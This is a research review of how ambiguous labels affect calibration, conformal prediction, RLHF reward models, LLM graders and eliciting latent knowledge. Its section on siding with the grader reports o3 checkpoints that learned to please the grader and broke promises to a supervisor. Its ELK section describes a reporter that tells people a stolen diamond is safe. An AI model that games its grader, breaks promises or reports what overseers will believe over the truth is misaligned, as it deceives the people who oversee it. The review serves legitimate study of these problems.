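A model that agrees better with annotators usually has a higher expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels. For teams that must keep that error low, Tao and colleagues suggest correcting the model for annotator disagreement and then applying ordinary temperature scaling. If the correction is also temperature scaling, it has no effect on the final model, because only the product of the two temperatures matters and fitting the second on majority labels gives the same product as ordinary scaling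 alone.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) ran a smaller check with three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. In all nine cases, a temperature fitted to ordinary labels gave a larger squared error than one fitted to annotator distributions. The difference averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to annotator distributions was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the one fitted to ordinary labels.

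The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the comparison temperature was chosen to minimise the same squared error on similar items. Its size is more informative, but the language figure may be too large. Dogah fitted the ordinary temperature on a separate validation set and the comparison temperature on half of the ChaosNLI items, which their creators had selected for disagreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from harder items rather than the kind of label. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting both temperatures on the same items, and they too found a larger effect on ChaosNLI than on CIFAR-10H. But they found a still larger effect on the skin images with simulated annotators, so the contrast is not simply between language and images.

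### When the network has memorised its labels

Better calibration labels can't always fix a network's calibration. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) studied networks that have fitted every training label in a region where two classes overlap. They show that such a network can remain poorly calibrated even with the best possible temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

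The paper's basic example has $k$ classes arranged in pairs along a line. Each class covers an interval of length 1, and the two intervals in a pair are shifted by $\alpha$, so they overlap by $1 - \alpha$. Different pairs are far apart. Where two intervals overlap, both classes are equally likely, so the right output is one half for each. With $\alpha = 0$, the two classes in a pair are duplicates, like "laptop" and "notebook".

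The theorem makes two assumptions about the network. First, at each training point, the given label's score exceeds every other score by more than $\ln k$, and the other scores stay within a constant of one another. Second, the given label's score changes little in a small neighbourhood around enough of the training points. The network then confidently predicts "laptop" near a training point labelled "laptop", even though half of the new examples there will be labelled "notebook".

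A simplified case shows why temperature can't repair this. Let all the classes except "laptop" have exactly the same score, and let $m = e^{\text{gap}/T}$, where the gap is the lead of "laptop" over the rest. Then

$$q_{\text{laptop}} = \frac{m}{m + k - 1}, \qquad q_{\text{notebook}} = \frac{1}{m + k - 1} .$$

Raising the temperature brings $m$ down towards 1, so the probability of "notebook" rises towards $1/k$ but never exceeds it. With a thousand classes, "notebook" can't get more than a probability of 0.1%, although it should get 50%. Changing the temperature can't make "notebook" more probable than "zebra", because the network gives both the same score.

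The best compromise in this case is $m = k - 1$. It gives "laptop" the correct 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over everything else, which leaves "notebook" with 0.05%. The KL divergence from the right answer is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(k-1)$, or 3.45 nats for a thousand classes. Giving every class the same probability would raise it to 6.21 nats.

Chidambaram and Ge's lower bound on the average divergence is proportional to $(1 - \alpha - 1/k)\ln k$, so it grows with the overlap and with the number of classes. The error of a uniform guess also grows like $\ln k$, which is why they describe scaled models as asymptotically "no better than random". This comparison is only about growth rates, and in the simplified case the scaled model's error is only a little more than half that of a uniform guess. With two classes, the error vanishes because a very high temperature gives each class a probability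 of one half.

The result extends to data with any number of dimensions, as long as the classes are about equally common, many of them overlap with a few others, and the examples are spread fairly evenly over the overlaps. The theorem applies to every network that meets the two assumptions, but it does not prove that ordinary training produces such a network.

The assumption about the other scores is the most doubtful, especially for duplicates. A network that has memorised "laptop" for one picture was also trained on many similar pictures labelled "notebook", so it may well score "notebook" far above "zebra". A higher temperature would then raise "notebook" first. Chidambaram and Ge checked that trained networks put a large gap between the highest score and the next one, on average 14.6 against 0.4 for CIFAR-10. This supports the assumption that the given label scores well above the others,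 but it does not test whether the remaining scores are close together.

A full-matrix correction could repair complete duplicates even if the assumption holds, by learning to split the probability in every confident "laptop" prediction between the two names. For a thousand classes, it would need to fit about a million numbers. It would also struggle with a partial overlap such as "cardigan" and "wool" if the network gave cotton and woollen cardigans the same scores, because those scores would not distinguish the pictures that needed the split.

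### How Mixup avoids the problem

Chidambaram and Ge's alternative is to change the training. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, with the label blended in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \text{target: } \lambda \text{ for } y_i \text{ and } 1 - \lambda \text{ for } y_j .$$

For example, a picture that is 70% one labelled "laptop" and 30% one labelled "notebook" has a target of 70% and 30%.

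The loss now also depends on the model's outputs between the original training points, so fitting those points is no longer enough. Where the classes overlap, points with the two labels are interspersed, and many different pairs can produce a blend at almost any location. Some pairs share a label and others combine both, so the best output there is a weighted average of their targets, which gives both classes a substantial share. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average divergence stays below a constant, regardless of the overlap or the number of classes. The constant is not zero, so the output need not be exactly 50/50.

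This proof needs more conditions than the proof against temperature scaling. The method may blend only points that are fairly close together, different groups of overlapping classes must be far apart, and the network must not be extremely confident at points that no blend can produce. In $d$ dimensions, the proof also requires blends of $d + 1$ points. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the method would have to blend 3,073 pictures at a time. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two at a time is enough for real networks.

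The first experiment compared ordinary training with temperature scaling to Mixup without temperature scaling, using two classes of artificial points in 300 dimensions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Overlap between the classes | Ordinary training, scaled | Mixup, two points | Mixup, five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.198 |
| Medium | 0.405 | 0.148 | 0.055 |
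| High | 0.469 | 0.195 | 0.102 |

Mixup did much better with medium or high overlap but worse with low overlap, where blending labels makes a network underconfident in clear cases. A second experiment created overlap between image classes by giving some pictures in each class the label of a partner class. Mixup had a much lower loss at every level of this label noise.

These experiments overstate how badly temperature scaling must do. At a very high temperature, any network gives all $k$ classes almost the same probability, so its loss is about $\ln k$, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. But the scaled networks had a loss of 4.30 on the artificial points with high overlap and 5.95 on CIFAR-10 with half the labels changed, so their temperatures must have been far from the best ones for the test data. The results show that Mixup beat temperature scaling as Chidambaram and Ge carried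 it out, but they can't confirm a theorem about the best possible temperature.

### Prediction sets that leave out too much

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a list of labels instead of one label and a probability. A dermatologist might find "eczema or psoriasis" more useful than "eczema, 55%". Conformal prediction builds lists that contain the correct label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The developer finds the threshold that the model's probability for the correct label reaches on 90% of the items in a calibration set. For a new item, the list contains every class whose probability is at least that high. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, as long as the new items come from the same source as the calibration set.

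The guarantee applies to whatever labels the developer used to set the threshold. In the portable computer example, the perfect model gives "laptop" a probability of 0.6 and the other word 0.4. With majority labels, the correct answer is always "laptop", so the threshold is 0.6 and every list contains only "laptop". These lists always include the majority label, but they include a random annotator's choice only 60% of the time. If random annotators supply the calibration labels, 40% of the correct answers have a probability of 0.4, so the threshold drops to 0.4 and every list contains both words.

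In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on photographs of skin problems. The data had 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible in each case, and a formula turned their rankings into a weight for each condition. With a target of 73% and a threshold fitted to the top-weighted condition, the lists contained that condition about as often as intended but covered only 62% of the dermatologists' total weight. In one example, the conditions missing from the list included melanoma.

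The proposed remedy is to draw several labels for each calibration case in proportion to the weights and fit the threshold to all of them. With ten labels per case, the lists reached the 73% target on average, but they grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. This gives a doctor more possibilities to consider, but the shorter lists were short partly because they left out diagnoses that other doctors thought plausible.

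The guarantee becomes weaker if the method draws more than one label per case, because the copies of a case are not independent. Stutz and colleagues can prove only that the lists miss at most twice as often as intended. For a coverage target of 73%, the guarantee is 46%, although the measured coverage was close to the target. Drawing a single label keeps the full guarantee but makes the results depend more on chance. Another version recovers nearly the full guarantee by setting aside some of the calibration cases.

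A list with two conditions doesn't show whether dermatologists would disagree or the model is uncertain. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a range of possible label distributions instead of a list of labels. The range contains the annotator distribution with a chosen probability. A narrow range around 50/50 indicates that experts are split, while a wide range indicates that the model is uncertain how they would divide.

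### Other lists and other annotators

Perfect calibration does not determine what a model should predict. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a problem typically has infinitely many calibrated models. Suppose 30% of the bags weighed in a shop contain lemons, and a scale gives "lemon" a probability of 30% for every bag and likewise gives every other product its overall frequency. The scale is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help identify what is in a particular bag.

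Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how the classes are defined. Suppose a model gives "laptop" 90% and "notebook" 10% for pictures of portable computers that annotators label "laptop" 60% of the time and "notebook" 40% of the time. Its ECE against their labels is 0.3. If the developer merges the two classes without changing the network or the pictures, the model gives the merged class 100%, every label matches, and the ECE is zero.

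Merging classes can also expose a calibration error. A model might give every picture 50% for "laptop", 30% for "notebook" and 20% for "desk", when half the labels are "laptop" and the other half are "notebook". Its top guess is right half the time, so the ECE is zero. After "laptop" and "notebook" are merged, the model gives the new class 80% when it should give 100%, and the ECE is 0.2. This can't happen if the model's whole list of probabilities is calibrated, and not just the top one, because those probabilities stay correct when some of them are added together. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes grouping classes in this way as one of several partial checks on a model. The check is useful when a developer suspects that two classes are duplicates, because it separates errors about what the object is from errors about which word the label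 uses.

Calibration also depends on which group of people the model is compared with. A model that gives "weasel" 60% for minks may be perfectly calibrated for a mixed pool of annotators, but the right figure is 100% for those who use the word broadly and 0% for the rest. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a set of votes can contain such subgroups, and that the pooled distribution may then represent none of them.

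## Do preference labels and AI graders have the same problem?

Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from preference labels, which have only two or three categories. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or, in some cases, can call a tie. Annotators often get no definition of "better", even though it has to cover poems, tax advice and requests for help with a burglary.

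Annotators can't compare every answer a chatbot might give, so developers train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts the annotators' choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

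$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} .$$

This is softmax with two classes, trained with cross-entropy, so the loss is again lowest when the model reproduces the labelling process. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, for whatever reasons, the loss is lowest when A's score is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) sorted preference datasets partly by how precisely their designers had defined what people should judge. OpenAI gave the annotators of WebGPT, an early question-answering system, a video and detailed instructions. A public website for comparing chatbots asked visitors only which answer was better. Anthropic named two qualities, "helpful" and "harmless", but its researchers wrote that they mostly let crowd workers interpret the words themselves. Kirk and colleagues think that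 an undefined word can suit a study of how opinions vary, but that a developer who wants a single standard has to write it down.

"Helpful" has the same problem as "weasel" if it is left undefined. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator could apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

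### Two readings of "helpful"

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. Answer A is a single sentence, B gives full instructions, and C gives the same instructions after a long introduction about the history of wine. If 60% of annotators take "helpful" to mean quick to read, they rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% take it to mean complete and rank them B, C, A.

If annotators compare only A and B, the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. A chatbot that simply maximises the score then gives everybody A, the single sentence, so the 40% of people who wanted instructions never get them.

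Adding C changes the winner. The table shows the scores that minimize the loss when annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (to B), 60% (to C) | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% (to A), 100% (to C) | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% (to A), 0% (to B) | 20% | 0 |

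Adding C to the list puts B first, even though nobody prefers C to B. The reward model now predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

This follows from the slope of the loss, which is zero at the minimum. For each answer $a$, that condition works out as

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) ,$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side adds up the model's predictions for $a$ against each rival, and the right side adds up the true shares. A higher score means higher predictions, so the answers with the highest average shares must get the highest scores.

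This way of ranking candidates is an old voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning follows it when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is what each annotator means by "helpful". The Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

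The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can set each answer's score separately. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise across prompts, so the rule won't describe its scores exactly.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons with an answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do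 give the right ranking if the hidden context acts as the same kind of random noise on every answer.

They tested the effect on Anthropic's data, in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used the models to score one safe and one harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers).

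| Training data and method | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last two rows, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, which should be wide where the two criteria conflict. Judging answers by the average did worse than ordinary scoring, so the benefit came from using the bottom of the range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward models but didn't train chatbots with them. A developer who knows which criterion each annotator used could also train a separate model for each criterion, but when annotators privately read "helpful" in different ways, there is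 no record of which reading each one used.

### Where annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often this happens in two datasets built largely from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Not counting pairs where every annotator had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

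The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common (38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2). Others included formatting, taste, and prompts with more than one sensible reading. For example, when told to "pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database), one chatbot described itself as a server and another printed a command prompt. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These percentages are rough, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with one another. Still, most of these disagreements would be hard to blame on carelessness.

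They then trained reward models and checked whether the score gaps were smaller on pairs that divided annotators. When a random contested pair from MultiPref was compared with a random agreed pair, the contested pair had the smaller gap only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's should in theory have helped, because the best gap for an evenly split pair is zero, but it gave 44%. The model apparently couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide annotators.

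Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would give two answers the same score whether everyone finds them equally good or people are evenly divided over which is better. Reward models that predict a range of scores can represent the difference. The best ones picked out the contested pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, with similar accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred. That is better than chance, but a developer who used them to find divisive prompts would miss many.

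Developers often use a language model in place of people to compare chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues also tested one as a judge. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. Where annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, it chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. This judge will therefore give lower scores to a chatbot whose developer has it refuse whenever some people would object, even though the annotators did not agree that complying was better.

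### Is there a preference to learn?

All these methods assume that annotators have preferences, even if those preferences differ. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses record no stable preference. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that people will give opinions on political questions they have never considered, and often give different ones months later.

They looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request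 in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the text was identical both times. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real attitude, 14 to preferences made up on the spot and only one to a genuine preference. These proportions can't be applied to preference data in general because the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency. They also judged that a person had no attitude partly because the text, such as a greeting, gave no reason to have one.

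In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is biased and won't average out. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could partly explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher ratings.

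They also argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. A more elaborate statistical model could allow for unreliable annotators, they say, but it would treat having no opinion and having a changeable one as different amounts of the same noise. The objection that current methods work well enough is harder to dismiss, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Also, their evidence comes from ratings, while Bradley–Terry models learn from comparisons, and a person whose ratings drift by 30 points might still reliably pick the better of two answers.

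Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame the way developers combine the judgements in *Hidden Consensus*. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If developers reward only the more popular answer, the chatbot learns to drop the other.

Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Three of them judged each prompt's answers, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of the prompt's judges accepted.

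The 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting an answer that lost. "Acceptable" is also a lower bar than "best", and a reward model could give two acceptable answers high scores while ranking one above the other.

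The two accounts imply opposite treatment, because a developer should discard responses that don't reflect a preference but keep a minority's considered view. Each account could be right about different prompts. Chua and colleagues asked each person only once, so we can't tell from their data whether the same people would accept the same answers a month later.

### Checking AI graders against people

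Before using a language model as a grader, developers usually compare its ratings with the majority label from human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this comparison can go wrong when more than one rating is reasonable.

Suppose 40% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, and 60% think that either "toxic" or "not toxic" would be fair. If the 60% have to choose and all pick "not toxic", that becomes the majority label. A grader that answers "toxic" is then marked wrong, although everyone would have accepted its answer. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for a response set, which contains every rating they consider reasonable. Here, 100% of the sets would include "toxic" and 60% would include "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone don't determine these figures,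 even if no rater makes a mistake. Adding a "maybe" option for people who find both ratings reasonable avoids the problem.

They tested five commercial models as graders on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Because the dataset has only forced choices, they had to assume how many of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the selected grader would agree with people on whether to remove a comment.

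| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Grader chosen by majority labels | Grader chosen by response sets | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

At an assumed share of 30%, the usual method selects a grader that matches people on 55% of comments when another would match them on 84%, which is the 34% shortfall that Guerdan and colleagues report. But at 20% or below, the usual method picks the best grader and the response-set method does worse, sometimes far worse. The results depend heavily on this share, which nobody had measured. They are a good reason to ask raters for response sets, but they don't give us a reliable way to guess what those sets would contain.

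Guerdan and colleagues later extended the work in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. According to a summary on daily.dev, that version covers nine models and eleven rating tasks, and Papernotes gives its largest improvement as 31%.

AI graders can also too readily accept a label that people reject. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested whether language models could check the labels in grammar benchmarks. Each item has two sentences, one of which is labeled acceptable. In the English benchmark BLiMP, for example, "James is pleasant to flee from" is supposed to be better than "James is apt to flee from". Human judges split evenly on that pair, but none of the seven AI validators rejected the label.

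About 20 people had judged each of 348 English sentence pairs, and on 19 pairs no more than half of them chose the benchmark's intended sentence. Three language models given the same choice agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people didn't support, compared with 47% for a single person. A validator that always accepted the benchmark's label would have agreed with people on about 95% of pairs and caught none of those labels.

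The English detection rates are imprecise because they are based on only 19 such pairs. The models did better on a Quebec French benchmark with 112 such pairs, catching 38% to 46% of them, while one person caught 50%. One possible reason for the difference is that BLiMP has been public since 2020, so the models may have learned its intended answers.

Tang and Qu also had the models rate each sentence separately, which caught more bad labels but rejected many good ones. Ten smaller language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the good pairs that the main filter rejected than on the good pairs it kept. Removing everything the filter rejected raised those models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. Tang and Qu found a similar gap of 13.4 points in a Dutch benchmark, using a method they had fixed in advance. The ranking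 of the ten models barely changed, so the filter mainly makes language models in general look better than they are.

### When the rules are written down

Some developers now write long documents describing how their models should behave and use language models to judge answers against those documents. A written rule can settle what "helpful" means, but two rules can conflict.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using more than 300,000 artificial requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that moving to cloud computing is guaranteed to halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed.

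They then had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where their answers were most alike. If very different answers to the same request all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other.

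A failure by all five models doesn't prove a contradiction, because they could share a fault or the judges could be wrong. The count also includes answers that the judges called ambiguous. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and the researchers traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the rules. The requests were designed to force a choice between values, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use.

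The judges' disagreements are the clearest link to arbitrary labels. The definition of "compliant" is many pages long, yet three capable models applied it differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews such tests, notes that annotators and training algorithms have to fill the gaps in a specification, which gives them considerable discretion over which answers count as better.

### Siding with the grader

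A model trained long enough against a grader might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of training. The copies had been through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities but had no safety training.

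A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader as long as users prefer what the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two versions of each copy. They trained one on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and the other on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both versions ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention the preferences, since stating them in the prompt might have alerted the model that it was being tested.

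The later copies sided with the grader more often, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. When the conflict was between two of these other parties, the results changed much less during training, so the later copies hadn't simply become more responsive to any document about what somebody wants.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then complete a job that required that tool.

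| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late copy had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result.

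Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the trend was weaker on some sets of tasks than on others. Training on invented documents may also have changed the model in ways they didn't check. They tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party, though less reliably when that party was users.

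"Do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same reward whenever the two agree, so the training target is underspecified. The image experiments had a similar problem, because a model could score well by learning patterns in how the labels were assigned.

But an image classifier that calls a domestic ferret a black-footed ferret has only learned which labels tend to go with which pictures. It would give the same answer even if the annotators had since changed their minds. The o3 copies changed their behaviour after reading about the grader, without any new rewards, so they were using information about the grader itself.

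This problem can also arise when the category isn't arbitrary. In one condition, the documents made clear that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but the late copy usually broke its promise anyway. Højmark and colleagues add that more training examples may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well on those too.

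## How can an intended concept be specified when labels do not settle it?

In the o3 experiment, invented documents described what each party wanted, so the researchers could check whose wishes the model followed. A harder problem arises when a model has information that its labelers lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault.

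An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's machinery. Before it acts, a part called the predictor works out what the security camera would show under a given plan. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. But the diamond would also look safe if the plan let a thief swap it for a good fake. To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't reveal it.

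An obvious remedy is to add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can reliably label only the scenarios they understand, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly in the others.

Two very different reporters would get the same loss in this training. The "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and expresses it in human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answer whenever people judge a scenario correctly. But when a fake fools people, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

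Labelling mistakes can break this tie in favour of the simulator. Take the training scenarios in which a thief really has taken the diamond, and suppose that 2% of these thefts fool the labellers. A simulator that predicts which ones will fool them can bring its loss close to zero. A reporter that knows only the truth does best by giving "stolen" a probability of 98%, and its average loss on these scenarios is

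$$-(0.98 \ln 0.98 + 0.02 \ln 0.02) \approx 0.098 \text{ nats.}$$

More labels of the same kind won't remove the gap. If the 2% were random mistakes instead, neither reporter could predict them, and both would have a minimum loss of 0.098. So mistakes that share a cause do more harm here than random ones.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because they were worried enough that the translator and the simulator fit correct labels equally well. They looked for a penalty that would make training favour the translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, since the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's variables to human concepts. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, that mapping might be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

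Another idea is to reward reporters that can answer before the predictor has finished working out the video. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond, while the simulator needs everything the camera will show. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that nobody will believe the diamond was stolen, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter trained to answer early could stop there and answer "safe".

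The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they keep looking if they find one plausible way for a method to fail. In practice, they would still train many reporters with different combinations of penalties.

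Image classifiers often repeated ImageNet's systematic labelling mistakes, as a human simulator would, but researchers knew this only because they had better labels to compare with. In the vault example, rewatching the video would not expose the fake, so the ImageNet results can't show whether a reporter trained on easy cases would answer truthfully about cases that nobody can check.

### Is the concept there to be found?

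A direct translator is possible only if the predictor's calculations contain something that corresponds to "diamond". John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims: that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world; that people's everyday concepts are such summaries; and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

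The argument comes from physics. When balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, any uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until only what the collisions leave unchanged is predictable. The only useful information is then the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, so anyone who predicts the box well has to use them. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

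*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions: once you know it, separate parts of the data give no further information about one another, and you can work it out from different parts of the data separately. The bias of a bent coin is approximately a natural latent. Once you know it, the first thousand tosses don't help you predict the next thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate it well. The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that two agents can translate between their concepts. The agents would still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

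Animal species meet this standard fairly well, since a mink's head, its feet and its DNA can each identify it. "Laptop" and "notebook" fail, because no part of a portable computer indicates which word an annotator will use. "Weasel" is harder because it can refer to two natural groups, the few small species that British speakers call weasels and the whole weasel family, and a model that predicts animals well may represent both. Even if the hypothesis were entirely true, a developer would still have to choose between them.

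Other researchers expect a capable model's concepts to differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a model that calculates with atoms where people think of solid objects, and one that predicts society without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messier mismatches, where a person might not recognise the model's concepts as concepts at all.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* adds that training may favour the wrong concept even if the right one exists. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that can mistake a good fake for a real one. A model that predicts what people will write or approve of needs to represent that procedure, including its mistakes. It has much less use for the concept people would reach if they studied biology indefinitely, and they might never settle on one. Asking the model for "an actual tree" doesn't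 solve the problem, because the model still has to interpret "actual".

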